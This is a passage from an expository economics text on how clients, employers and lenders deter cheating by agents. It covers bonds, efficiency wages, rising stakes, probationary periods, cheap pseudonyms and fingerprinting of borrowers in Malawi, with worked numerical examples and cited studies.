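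If he could earn 20 a round elsewhere and the firm withholds 20 a round, the fund takes fifty rounds to reach 1,000 without interest, or twenty-six with interest at 5.26%. Few people could go without pay for close to fifty rounds, and the employer would be exposed to theft for most of that time. If the firm discovers every theft, the fund needs only 100, which takes five rounds.

Akerlof and Katz found that paying a premium often costs a firm less than tolerating cheating early in a career. In their basic model, the firm promises the worker 1,000 at retirement on top of what he could have earned elsewhere. The firm must promise this much to keep him honest on his last day, and the same promise keeps him honest on every earlier day at no further cost. So efficiency wages survive Carmichael's objection if, for whatever reason, workers do not post bonds.

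### Why large bonds are rare

In practice, workers almost never post a deposit. Akerlof and Katz note that in 1986 the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants between $250 and $1,000 for a course, which was unusual enough to make the newspapers.

One obvious explanation is that workers do not have the money. The adviser in the running example earns 10 a round, so he would need more than eighty rounds to save for a bond of 810. If he borrowed the money instead, the lender would have to trust him before the client could. The threat of a bad reference reduces the bond he needs. If news of his dismissal would cost him 300 in lost income elsewhere, the bond falls from 810 to 510, which is still 51 rounds of earnings.

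The other standard explanation is that the client might cheat. Once she holds 810 of the adviser's money, she can keep it by accusing him falsely. If his work is worth 15 a round more to her than anyone else's, the relationship is worth 285 to her today, and he would be unwise to deposit more than that. But if one theft in ten is discovered, a deposit of 285 on top of his pay deters only thefts of up to 47.5. A lower chance of detection requires a larger deposit, which increases what she could gain from a false accusation.

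Giving the forfeited money to someone else only partly stops an employer from abusing a worker's bond. Baseball teams give the fines they collect from players to charity, so the teams do not profit directly. But Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) argue in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* that an employer could still use the threat of forfeiture to make a worker work harder or accept lower pay.

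They doubt, however, that either explanation is enough. Most workers have some savings, so if money were the only obstacle, employers would at least take whatever bond workers could afford or pay them nothing at first. If fear of false accusations were the main problem, large firms with reputations to protect could ask for bigger bonds and pay less than small firms do, but they pay more at every level of experience. This comparison is only suggestive, because large firms may have other reasons to pay well, such as finding it harder to supervise their staff.

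### Why employers still watch their workers

A firm that could ask for a bond of any size would have little reason to spend money on monitoring. If the chance of detection fell from one in ten to one in a hundred, it could raise the adviser's bond from 810 to 9,810 and save the cost of the inspectors. In Dickens and colleagues' simplest model, the firm does best to spend nothing on monitoring, pay the ordinary wage and rely on a large bond, since it will occasionally catch someone even without looking. Olken draws a similar conclusion from Becker and Stigler's scheme, but adds that large entry fees would encourage the state to dismiss officials without cause, so some auditing is still worthwhile.

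Real firms monitor their employees more than the simple theory predicts. In 1983, about 7% of American private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, although supervisors also organise work. Bank of America had twenty people and spent about $1 million a year monitoring the 3,500 employees of its credit card division. Many companies checked every expense claim, whereas the theory would have them check a few and punish any fraud severely. Dickens and colleagues cite estimates that employees still stole between $15 billion and $56 billion a year.

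They doubt that monitoring protects innocent workers from losing a large bond because of a mistake. One reason is that workers strongly objected when employers introduced more accurate computer monitoring.

The law is a more plausible reason. English and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that makes one party pay far more than the harm it caused. A court might well refuse to let a client keep 810 because of a theft of 100, even though a smaller bond would not have deterred the theft. Dismissal can cost a worker just as much, but courts treat it as an ordinary business decision. Dickens and colleagues admit that few employment cases have tested these limits. That would be surprising if employers often wanted larger penalties.

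Dickens and colleagues suspect that fairness matters most. Asking new employees for a bond signals that the firm expects them to steal, and people who would have worked hard out of goodwill may stop doing so. Managers may also refuse to impose a punishment that seems much worse than the offence, in which case the bond deters nobody. Dickens and colleagues also use fairness to partly answer Carmichael. If workers are loyal because the firm has treated them well, an employer who charges them for the job may lose the loyalty that made the higher wage worth paying. For similar reasons, landlords often charge good tenants less than the market rent, while bicycle rental shops take a deposit. Dickens and colleagues reach this conclusion mainly by finding the alternatives inadequate and don't measure how much a bond would lower morale, so it is a reasonable guess rather than an established result.

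Spending more on monitoring doesn't always lead to a penalty for betrayal either. In an experiment in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit of a village road project from 4% to 100%, but the share of spending that went missing fell only from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found a problem in 90% of the villages, but most were faults in procedure, such as missing receipts, and few proved theft. An adviser who has posted a deposit has little to fear from an audit that leaves the client suspicious but unable to justify keeping the deposit.

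Monitoring and deferred pay work best together. Akerlof and Katz found in their 1986 paper that a firm should watch new workers most closely and relax as their trust funds grow. The 1989 paper adds that the firm can start workers in jobs where cheating is easy to spot, then move them to more responsible work once they have enough to lose. If there are enough such starting jobs, the firm doesn't have to pay a premium. The worker whose employer withholds 20 a round has 200 to lose after ten rounds. If one theft in ten is discovered, that is enough to protect a decision worth 20 but not one worth 100.

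## How quickly should the stakes grow?

A client who starts her adviser on small decisions has to choose how quickly to give him larger ones. In the running example, he earns a flat 10 a round whatever the size of the decision, so a smaller stake always makes honesty more attractive. Many advisers charge a percentage instead. A smaller decision then reduces both the adviser's fee and what he could gain by being dishonest, so it doesn't necessarily make honesty more attractive.

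### When pay rises with the stake

Suppose the adviser earns 10% of each stake and the client discovers every theft before the next round. If every stake is 100, his future pay is worth 190 to him today, as before. If every stake is 1, it is worth 1.9. Either way he stands to lose 1.9 times what he could steal, so shrinking all the stakes equally doesn't change his incentive to steal. That incentive depends on how large a decision is compared with the ones he expects later. A single decision can be up to 1.9 times the usual size, as long as the stakes return to normal afterwards.

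Suppose she discovers only half of all thefts. If he steals 100, he has a one-half chance of losing a future worth 190, so his expected loss is 95. If every stake is 1 instead, his expected loss is 0.95. At any constant stake, he expects to lose only 95% of what he steals, so he steals however small she makes the stake.

Growth can close this gap, because the future pay he risks losing then comes from decisions larger than the current one. If stakes start at 100 and rise by 1% a round, he earns 10.1 next round and 1% more each round after. The relationship is then worth 10.1/(1 − 0.95 × 1.01) = 249 valued at the next round, or 237 today. Half of that is 118, which is more than the 100 now at stake, so he stays honest.

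More generally, suppose his pay is a fraction r of each stake and stakes grow at a rate γ. Let x = δ(1 + γ), which is the value today of next round's pay as a fraction of this round's. As long as x is below 1, he stays honest if

p × r × x/(1 − x) ≥ 1

The table gives the slowest growth that satisfies this condition when r is 0.1 and δ is 0.95.

| Chance that the client discovers a theft | Expected loss at constant stakes, as a share of the temptation | Slowest growth per round that keeps him honest | A stake of 100 after 100 rounds at that rate |
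|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 190% | −4.3% | About 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.25% | 128 |
| 25% | 47.5% | 2.7% | About 1,400 |
| 10% | 19% | 4.2% | About 6,200 |

If she discovers every theft, he stays honest even while the stakes shrink. If she discovers half, very slow growth is enough to keep him honest. If she discovers one in ten, the stakes have to double about every seventeen rounds, and few clients could keep that up for long.

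### Where growth stops

Eventually the client runs out of larger decisions. Suppose she discovers half of all thefts and raises the stake by 1% a round until it reaches 200. The stake then stays constant, so the adviser's expected loss from stealing is only 95% of the temptation, and he steals.

He has no reason to steal any earlier. In the round before the top he could take 198, but he would lose about 199 in expectation, including his chance to steal at the top. The margin is wider on the lower steps. So he deals honestly all the way up and reaches the top with the same record as an adviser who would never steal.

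A client who foresees this will not let him reach 200. But if she stops at 198, then 198 is the top, and he steals there instead. The same reasoning applies to every lower step. Growth keeps him honest only while he expects more of it, so the client has to know from the start what will protect her when the growth ends.

If she discovers half of thefts, she needs very little extra protection. She could raise the chance of detection to about 53%, pay him 10.5% of each stake instead of 10%, or hold a bond worth a tenth of the stake. If she discovers only one theft in ten, she would need to pay him more than half of each stake or hold a bond of about eight times the stake, an expense that growth would only have postponed.

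She might hide the maximum stake from him. This helps if, at every step, he expects enough further growth to make up for the chance that the stakes have already peaked. But an adviser who knows roughly how much money she has can probably guess the maximum.

### When both sides know the end date

Rising stakes are especially dangerous if the adviser knows which round is the last, because the largest decision then comes when he has no later rounds to lose. If the client accepts that he will steal in the last round, she can still work out which earlier stakes are safe.

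Suppose the client would discover every theft and the last stake is 100. In the last round, a selfish adviser can collect a fee of 10 and steal the 100. One round earlier, that prospect is worth 104.5 to him, so he won't steal a stake of 104.5 or less. The limit is 109 the round before that, and 155 ten rounds before the end. The largest safe stake therefore falls by about 4% a round as the end approaches, even if his record is perfect.

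Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, make the same point about games with a fixed number of rounds. The future is worth less every round, so players have less and less reason to raise the stakes. In one such game they cite, theory predicts that the player deciding whether to trust grows less likely to do so over time, even when the other player has never let her down. They also cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues (2004) with employers and workers, in which successful relationships had high wages and effort from the beginning. A client who hires a consultant for one year might therefore raise the stakes for a few months while she learns about him, then lower them well before the contract ends.

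### Growth that hides a bad adviser

So far the adviser has been patient enough to make deterrence possible. Suppose instead that his discount factor is 0.8. If the stakes stay constant, his future pay is worth only 0.4 times what he could steal, so he will steal sooner or later even if the client is sure to catch him. The client would like him to steal while the stakes are small.

If he steals now, he gets this round's stake. If he waits one round, he gets next round's stake plus pay equal to 10% of it. Together these are worth 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of next round's stake today, so he waits only if the next stake is more than 1/0.88 ≈ 1.136 times the present one.

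Suppose the client starts with a stake of 12.5 and wants to reach 100. If she doubles the stake each round, an impatient adviser behaves well at 12.5, 25 and 50, then steals 100. If she raises it by 10% a round, he steals 12.5 in the first round and she dismisses him, having lost 87.5 less. But if the adviser is trustworthy, the slower path takes her twenty-two rounds to reach 100 instead of three.

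Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) describe the same difficulty in *Building rational cooperation*. Low early stakes make it safer to cooperate with a stranger, but they also mean that someone gives up little by cooperating to lure the other person into a larger deal, so early good conduct can arouse suspicion.

The slow path does not expose an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95. He would rather wait a round than steal even if the stakes do not grow, since 0.95 × 1.1 is more than 1. Like the patient enemy in Sobel's model, he keeps a clean record until a decision is large enough to make stealing worthwhile.

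### Keeping to a slow path

After one honest round, a client who has chosen the slow path will be tempted to leave it. An impatient adviser would have stolen in that round, so she seems to have found a patient one, and both of them would now gain by raising the stake straight to 100. But an impatient adviser who expects this will stay honest in the first round, because a theft of 100 next round, with the fee, is worth 88 to him today, compared with the 12.5 he could take now. She then learns nothing from the honest round. The slow path exposes an impatient adviser only if he believes that she will stick to it.

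Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled two partners who are each unsure of the other's motives. They set the stakes together, and either can cooperate or betray the other at any time. Their relationship can follow many paths, including ones that start small. Watson found that a strong condition on how the partners renegotiate their plan along the way selects a single path, which starts small.

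In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), Watson dropped that condition, so the partners can hold themselves to a plan, and looked for the most efficient arrangements. The stakes still generally start small and grow, but good and bad types separate quickly, which Watson contrasts with the 1999 result. Two good partners can also build a relationship however pessimistic they are about each other at first. One possible explanation is that the first stake can be tiny, so even a small chance of a valuable partnership is worth the risk.

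A client who can commit herself to a schedule of stakes can choose one that exposes bad advisers early. If she cannot, she should choose one that neither side will want to abandon after a few good rounds, and expect to learn about the adviser more slowly. A bank that applies the same published rules to thousands of customers can probably commit itself, because other customers would soon learn of any exception. A private client with one adviser has no such outside pressure and must rely on her own patience to keep to the schedule.

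### Trial orders

In some relationships, a large jump after a small start is sensible. Kartal and colleagues note that gradual growth is common in trade between firms, and a buyer dealing with an unfamiliar factory abroad will often place a small order before a large one. The buyer is partly testing whether the factory can meet the specification and deliver on time. An incapable factory cannot pass this test by behaving well until the stakes rise, as a dishonest adviser can, so one good trial may justify a full order.

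Suppose an importer must spend an unrecoverable 1,000 before placing a large order, and will make a profit of 500 if the factory is capable. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it is. If she orders at once, her expected loss is 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 500 = 100. She could instead run a trial that costs 50 and reliably shows whether the factory is capable. The trial delays any profit by a round, which reduces its value by 5%, but she then spends the 1,000 only if the factory is capable. Her expected gain is 0.95 × 0.6 × 500 − 50 = 235.

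A trial would not be worthwhile if she already thought the factory was 95% likely to be capable, because she could expect to make 425 by ordering right away and 401 by holding a trial first. A trial would also be less useful if she could easily find another factory, because she could pass over doubtful ones and keep looking.

The trial has to resemble the real order. The importer learns little from a hundred plain shirts about whether a factory can make ten thousand lined jackets. Because a trial mainly tests skill, she may still want to limit how much she pays in advance.

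### Rising stakes when the client is the suspect

Raising the stakes can also keep information flowing between people who do not trust each other. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives the example of a manufacturer who knows more about demand than a retailer and recommends a price to her. Everyone knows that the manufacturer wants a price that matches demand, but only the retailer knows whether she wants the same price or a higher one.

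If the manufacturer were sure that the retailer wanted a much higher price, he would no longer tell her the truth about demand. When demand was high, he would understate it so that her markup brought the price back to roughly the right level. She would expect this and ignore him. So a biased retailer who sets the price she really wants reveals her bias and gets no useful information afterwards. To avoid this, she may follow his recommendations for a while.

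The payoffs in their model show how fast the stakes have to rise. Demand is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual price and its ideal price, multiplied by the season's importance. Suppose a biased retailer's ideal price is 1 above the manufacturer's.

- If she follows his recommendation this season, she misses her own ideal by 1, so she loses 1 times this season's importance.
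- In return she has good information for one more season. Without it she would have to guess, miss by one half and lose a quarter of next season's importance.

She is indifferent if next season is four times as important as this one. Over four seasons the stakes would then be 1, 4, 16 and 64, and the last season would account for three quarters of the total. If her ideal were only 0.6 above his, each season would need to be just 1.44 times as important as the one before. The paper's general result is that the larger the potential conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. Both sides also prefer to spread the total over as many seasons as they can, so when the potential conflict is large, the stakes stay very small for a long time and then rise steeply near the end.

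The manufacturer in this model does not want to find out early that a retailer is biased, because he could then no longer inform her credibly. Even if she is biased, he is better off informing her than leaving her to guess. In equilibrium, a biased retailer sometimes reveals her bias and sometimes follows his recommendation, so her reputation improves gradually each time she follows it. Atakan and colleagues derive these results for the equilibria that are best for both sides. This gradual rise is the only such outcome when the potential bias is large and the retailer starts with a poor reputation.

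### Does the same path work for a suspect adviser?

The client in the running example has the opposite problem. Her interests are known, but the adviser's are hidden, and only he has the information. She can punish him only by ignoring him, and only if she finds out in time that he lied.

Suppose she does find out after each round whether the adviser lied, and that he may be an enemy who gains whatever she loses. As in the Paris experiment, she loses the full weight of the decision if she believes a lie and a quarter of it if she ignores him. If he lies now instead of next round, he gains the weight of this decision but gives up three quarters of the weight of the next, because she will ignore him then. He is willing to wait if the next decision has at least a third more weight than this one.

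So rising stakes can make even an enemy tell the truth for a time. To see whether the client benefits, suppose she faces three decisions with weights of 9, 12 and 16, each a third larger than the last, and believes the adviser until she catches him lying.

| How she divides a total weight of 37 | When an enemy does best to lie | What he costs her |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3, 12.3, 12.3 | First decision | 18.5 |
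| 9, 12, 16 | Any of the three | 16 |
| 3, 9, 25 | Third decision | 25 |
| Any division, if she always ignores him | Never | 9.25 |

The path of 9, 12 and 16 limits her loss to 16 no matter when he lies, and no other way of dividing the same total gives a lower limit. With equal stakes he has reason to lie at once, and with a steeper rise he has reason to wait for the last decision. The reasoning of Atakan and colleagues carries over this far, because the best path again leaves the suspect party indifferent about when to cheat.

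But she would do even better to ignore him. The manufacturer gains from talking to a biased retailer, whereas a client gains nothing from listening to an enemy who is waiting for the right moment to lie. Raising the stakes is worthwhile for her only because the adviser might be a friend, whose advice would save her the whole 9.25. With the weights above, she should listen if the chance that he is an enemy is below about 58%.

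Baghirov (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, studied a milder kind of hidden interest. The bad agent in his model prefers the same action whatever the facts, like a contractor who recommends the same design for every site. The principal can spread a project over three periods and decide after each one whether to keep the agent. Her best plan is to start small and raise the stakes so that, in each period, a bad agent is indifferent between building a reputation and taking his preferred action. Baghirov tested this online by comparing one equal division of the stakes with three rising ones. Principals earned more with rising stakes, and agents had stronger reasons to protect their reputations when the first stake was smaller. He reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to tell how much a real principal would gain.

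It also matters who sets the schedule. Atakan and colleagues mention a financial adviser who controls the stakes by choosing which investment opportunities to present and when. This is harmless in their model because the adviser's interests are known. But an adviser whose interests are in doubt could use the same power to bring forward the large decision as soon as the client believed him, so the client should keep control of the schedule.

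### What happens in the laboratory?

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest effect of gradual growth. In each of twelve periods, every member of a group decided whether to contribute a set amount, the stake, to a joint project that paid off only if everyone contributed. For the first six periods, some groups faced a constant high stake, some a constant low stake, and some a stake that rose a little each period. For the last six, all groups faced the same high stake.

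In the final period, 61.1% of the groups with gradual growth succeeded, compared with 33.3% of those that jumped from the low stake to the high one and 16.7% of those that started high. The groups that jumped had also started low, so the small steps themselves seem to have helped. People from the gradual groups were also 12.2 percentage points more likely to contribute when they first joined a new group, but they became less willing when their new partners let them down.

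Nobody in this experiment could gain by cheating. Each person did best by contributing if everyone else did, and the only danger was that someone else would lose confidence. Raising the stakes gradually helped people believe in one another, which is useful in a team, but a client can learn little from this result about an adviser who would profit by betraying her.

Andreoni and Samuelson did give people a reason to cheat, by having them play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. In this game each player earns more by cheating whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. Andreoni and Samuelson kept the total stakes fixed and varied how much fell in the second game. A larger second game gives people a stronger reason to cooperate in the first and win their partner's trust, but if it is too large, mutual cooperation in the first game is more likely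 to be followed by cheating in the second. They found that players earn most when the second stake is one and a half to two times the first. Ye and colleagues point out, however, that cooperation at the higher stake was low, and suggest that their own result differed because Andreoni and Samuelson's players could profit from a partner's cooperation by cheating.

The experiment by Kartal and colleagues is the closest to the client's position. They recruited 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. A sender chose between no trust and low, medium or high trust, and a trusted receiver could either repay the trust or keep more for himself. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of continuing. In a second version, the sender could choose only high trust or none. One receiver in eight was a computer that always repaid.

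The receivers' payoffs show how raising the stakes in steps can expose a bad agent before the stakes reach their highest level. A receiver valued a payoff in the next round at half its value in the current one, and earned 15 in any round without trust.

| Trust level | If he repays | If he defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22 | 42 |
| Medium | 36 | 72 |
| High | 42 | 80 |

At low trust, a selfish receiver gains 20 by defaulting. If he repays and the sender then offers medium trust, he can default there and get 57 more than he would without trust. That is worth 28.5 today, so he waits. At medium trust, he gains 36 by defaulting. Waiting for high trust would get him 65 more next round, worth 32.5 today, so he defaults at once. Compared with trusting no one, a sender who passes through the medium level loses 12 to such a receiver, and a sender who skips it loses 24.

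Many people behaved roughly as this calculation predicts. Senders began with low trust in 54% to 69% of pairings, depending on the payoffs. In the first round of the basic version, human receivers repaid low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. Repaying low trust was a poor guide to how a receiver would treat a larger amount.

However, starting small did not always leave people better off. Kartal and colleagues measured both players' combined earnings on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full cooperation in every round).

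| Version of the game | Gradual trust possible | Only high trust or none |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger losses when trust fails | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gains when trust succeeds | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gains, and three receivers in eight always default | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. In the basic version, enough receivers were trustworthy that most senders offered high trust when they had no smaller option. Time spent testing good partners was therefore mostly wasted. When three in eight receivers were computers that always defaulted, few senders offered high trust, and the smaller steps made some cooperation possible. Even then, senders who could start small earned slightly less than they would have by never trusting anyone, and those who could not start small did considerably worse.

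So the right speed depends on how many bad agents the client is likely to meet, which she may not know. *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) also compares small, rising investments with a single investment and with less restricted ones, and describes the results as mixed.

Testing may also change how people behave. Receivers who were offered high trust in the first round tended to repay it more often when the sender had no smaller option. Kartal and colleagues suggest that frequent testing may have led receivers to think the sender expected them to default, which made decent people feel less obliged to repay. They also suggest that some receivers may have misunderstood the simpler game and repaid by mistake, while the gradual version taught them what was in their interest.

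## What does a probationary period test, and what stops an agent from starting afresh?

A client who doesn't want to plan a long series of rising stakes can use two stages. For the first few months, the adviser works on small decisions, or for low pay, or on terms that let her dismiss him without giving a reason. If she keeps him after that, he moves to ordinary terms. Employers call the first stage a *probationary period*.

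Probation can show the client how good the adviser is at the job. It can also make each new start expensive enough that a dishonest adviser cannot profit from a string of short stays with different clients. A period designed for one purpose may be useless for the other. Suppose the client pays the full 10 a round during probation and limits the stake to 20, which may be plenty for judging the adviser's skill. If he can always find another client who has never heard of him, the threat of dismissal does not deter him. He can steal 20 from each client in the first round and, with his pay, make 30 a round, three times what he would earn honestly.

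### Learning about ability

Kuhnen and Oyer (2012), in *Exploration for Human Capital*, compare hiring to other investments that a firm cannot easily undo. Probation lets the firm learn how productive someone is before it commits, much as a trial order lets an importer learn whether a factory is capable. Probation is worth more when the firm is less sure about the candidate.

Probation can also sort people before they start work. Loh's *Employment Probation as a Sorting Mechanism* (1994) found, from a 1982 survey of American employers, that workers who accepted jobs with probation tended to be more efficient and less likely to quit than those who took jobs without it. His explanation is that people who expect to fail or leave early do not apply. Employers who use probation may also differ in other ways that could explain the result, such as choosing their staff more carefully. But probation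 would not deter an adviser who plans to behave well for three months and steal in the fourth, because he expects to pass.

Testing also costs money, and *A Sorting Model of Labor Contracts* shows that firms competing for good workers can test so many workers that total output falls.

### What happens when probation ends?

When probation ends, people's incentives change but their abilities rarely do. Ichino and Riphahn (2004), in *Absenteeism and employment protection*, studied a large Italian bank that could dismiss new employees at will for their first three months. After that, if a judge found that the bank had dismissed someone without good reason, the bank had to take that person back and pay the lost wages.

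Ichino and Riphahn followed 858 people whom the bank hired between January 1993 and February 1995. They counted the days each person missed through illness in the first 52 weeks, of which the first 12 were probation. Absence rose from 0.68% of working time during probation to 1.50% afterwards. Over a full year of five-day weeks, those rates equal about 1.8 and 3.9 days.

The same people were in the sample throughout, so the rise in absence cannot come from a change in who was working there. It was just as large after Ichino and Riphahn controlled for the season, the workers' characteristics, the branch and the passage of time. In the journal version, *The effect of employment protection on worker effort* (2005), they add that absence jumped when probation ended, particularly among men, whereas it would have risen gradually if new employees had been picking up their colleagues' habits.

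The weaker threat of dismissal is therefore the most likely explanation. The end of probation lowered p in the condition g ≤ δpV. The bank could still see who was absent, and the job was still worth having, but absence was much less likely to lead to dismissal.

The study is weaker evidence about character. Some of the extra absence may come from people who had gone to work ill during probation and later stayed home when ill, and Ichino and Riphahn note that working while ill can infect colleagues. The increase was only about two days a year. An employer who relied on the first 12 weeks would have underestimated later absence by half, but correctly concluded that these people nearly always came to work. A day at home is also a much smaller temptation than theft, so we cannot tell from these figures how many would have done something worse once they felt safe.

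Ichino and Riphahn found a similar pattern among German public employees, who are almost impossible to dismiss once they are 40 and have 15 years' service. Employees with this protection missed 6.7% of working days, compared with 4.3% for other public employees. Adjusting for age, health and kind of job reduced the gap to about 1.6 percentage points.

### Leaving a bad name behind

Dismissal hurts an adviser much less if he can return under a new identity, as people easily could on the early internet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a press report about a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and won its sympathy with a false story. After the members found out and expelled her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and later another group, where she claimed to be dying of AIDS. In a different case, a girl deceived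 a group for parents of premature babies for months. The members then agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick model a large population in which each person plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, both get 0. Each round some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record attached to every name.

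When names are permanent, everyone can cooperate if players treat newcomers well and punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. But if players can change names at will, a cheater can come back under a new name and be treated well as a newcomer. The others could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large population someone will always cheat by mistake or for fun, so cooperation would soon collapse.

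In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers must cooperate for one round before they become established, even though established players sometimes cheat them during it. Anyone who cheats and then changes names has to go through that round again. If a tenth of players leave each round, established players need to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time to make changing names unprofitable. The average player then loses about 0.53 of the 10 that full cooperation would have earned over a career, or roughly 5%.

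Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does noticeably better than letting established players take something from newcomers. Established players have to do better than newcomers, since otherwise people would gain by changing names. Taking from newcomers creates this gap with the least waste, because somebody gains what the newcomers lose. If newcomers just spend time on low stakes instead, much of what they give up benefits nobody.

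Most newcomers have done nothing wrong, but they get worse terms because nobody can tell them apart from the few who have just changed names to escape a bad reputation. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but post them to an established buyer at once. In an online market for Magic playing cards, a newcomer had to send a card first and hope the established trader would send one back.

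### How much must a new name cost?

Suppose the client in the running example discovers every theft. If the adviser can take a new name for free and find another client at once, losing the first client does him no harm, so he steals 100 every round.

Now suppose that each new name costs him c, paid at the start of his first round under that name. If he steals, he gains 100 today and pays c next round, which is equivalent to paying 0.95c today. The rest of his future is unchanged. He stays honest if 0.95c is at least 100, so the entry cost must be at least about 105.3. The table shows what an established adviser's choices are worth to him today.

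| Cost of a new name | Stays honest | Steals once, then is honest under a new name | Steals every round under new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 300 | 2,200 |
| 50 | 200 | 252.5 | 1,250 |
| 105.3 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 150 | 200 | 157.5 | −650 |

Honest newcomers pay the same entry cost. An honest career is worth 200 at the start, so after paying 105.3 a newcomer has 94.7 left. An honest newcomer who wants to work for only eight rounds would earn about 67, less than the entry cost, and so would stay out.

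An entry cost can protect only a limited stake, because no honest newcomer would pay more than the 200 they could gain. The largest safe stake is therefore 0.95 × 200 = 190, the same as the original cap, and at that stake the entry cost leaves an honest newcomer with no gain. If the client discovers only one theft in ten, protecting a stake of 100 requires an entry cost of 100/(0.95 × 0.1), or about 1,053, which no honest newcomer would pay.

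Probation can serve as the entry cost. If the adviser only covers his costs during probation and has nothing to steal, each round he gives up the 10 he would otherwise have earned. Over fifteen rounds, he gives up earnings worth about 107 at the start, which is just enough. The client may need only three rounds to judge his skill.

But those fifteen rounds do little to protect her once they are over. After that, the probation he would have to serve with his next client is what deters him from stealing from her. If other clients trust newcomers immediately, he can steal and move on without serving another probation. Each client would like to attract good advisers by offering a shorter probation, and the more clients do so, the less probation protects any of them.

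### Fees and permanent names

An entry fee wastes less than a long probation, because whoever collects the money can use it. Friedman and Resnick point out that, unlike a bond, a fee also needs no authority to decide who has misbehaved. But people differ in how much a given sum matters to them. In one of their examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. If a tenth of players leave each round, the example's figures imply that keeping rich players honest takes a fee of about 111. That fee would exclude poor players, who can expect to gain only 10 from a whole career.

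They propose instead that an intermediary give each person at most one special name for a particular setting, such as all health support groups. Encryption can prevent even the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. People may still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do. There is then no need to impose dues or a fee on newcomers who use the special name, because they cannot get a second one if they cheat.

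The intermediary has to know when two applications come from the same person, which is difficult where many people lack reliable identity papers. Deciding what counts as the same applicant is even harder when the agent is a company that can close and register again, or an AI model that its owner can copy or replace with a new version.

### Fingerprinting borrowers in Malawi

In rural Malawi in 2007, lenders had no reliable way to identify borrowers. The Malawi Rural Finance Corporation, a state-owned lender, relied on its loan officers to recognise them, but half of the officers in one study had been at their branch for two years or less. When an officer moved away, the branch lost much of what he knew about borrowers. The lender's managers believed, based only on anecdotes, that defaulters were taking out new loans under false names.

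Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, tested whether borrowers would behave differently if they could not borrow under a new name. They worked with 214 clubs of farmers, 3,206 people in total, who could apply for loans to grow paprika. Every club was told that defaulters would get no more credit and that reliable borrowers could get larger loans. Staff also fingerprinted everyone in about half of the clubs, chosen at random, then rescanned one farmer's thumb to show that a computer could recognise him. Both groups had therefore heard the threat, but only the fingerprinted farmers had reason to think that using a new name would not get them another loan after a default.

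In the end, 1,147 farmers borrowed an average of about $117 each. Giné and colleagues used the records of borrowers who had not been fingerprinted to work out how repayment varied with factors such as age, past borrowing and location. They then predicted how much of the loan each farmer would repay, and divided all the borrowers into five groups by predicted risk.

| Borrowers | Share of the loan repaid within two months of the due date |
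|---|---|
| Riskiest fifth, no fingerprints | 66.7% |
| Riskiest fifth, fingerprints | 92.2% |
| Other four fifths | No clear effect of fingerprinting |

The three safest groups repaid 93% to 95% on average, so there was little room for improvement. Across all borrowers, fingerprinting raised the share eventually repaid by only about 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The large effect in the riskiest fifth is what the theory predicts, since the threat of losing future credit can do little to change the behavior of someone who would have repaid anyway.

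Among the riskiest farmers, those who had been fingerprinted also spent more on seed for paprika, the one crop whose proceeds the lender could collect directly. They seem to have taken smaller loans and used more fertiliser too, but these estimates are less certain. Loan officers treated fingerprinted borrowers and the others alike, so the change probably came from the borrowers.

Sorting borrowers by predicted risk could have exaggerated the result, because an area where borrowers without fingerprints happened to repay badly would have looked risky. To check, Giné and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, using some of the borrowers without fingerprints to make the predictions and the rest for the comparison. The effect in the riskiest fifth remained.

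The estimated benefits to the lender were 2.34 times the cost of fingerprinting. Honest farmers did not have to pay a fee or accept worse terms, though they gave up some privacy. The study covered a single season, and the lender had not yet used a fingerprint to turn anyone away, so the farmers were responding to what they expected it to do. Most of them also had a lot to lose, because few could get formal credit elsewhere. A borrower with several lenders to choose from would have less reason to fear exclusion by one of them, unless the lenders shared their records.

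## How do lenders and traders find the largest amount that will be repaid?

A credit limit is a stake cap on a borrower, the most he may owe at one time. Economists can calculate it more exactly than any other stake cap because a borrower who doesn't repay gains exactly what the lender loses, whereas a client has to guess how much her adviser gains for every unit she loses. The borrower also can't hide the missing payment, so the lender mainly needs to know how much he values being able to borrow again.

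### Borrowers whom no court can reach

This value matters most when the borrower is a government. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) is about countries that borrow from private lenders abroad and may later refuse to pay. Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986) point out that creditors cannot seize such a country's assets. The traditional test of solvency is therefore little help, because a country can be rich enough to repay and still prefer not to.

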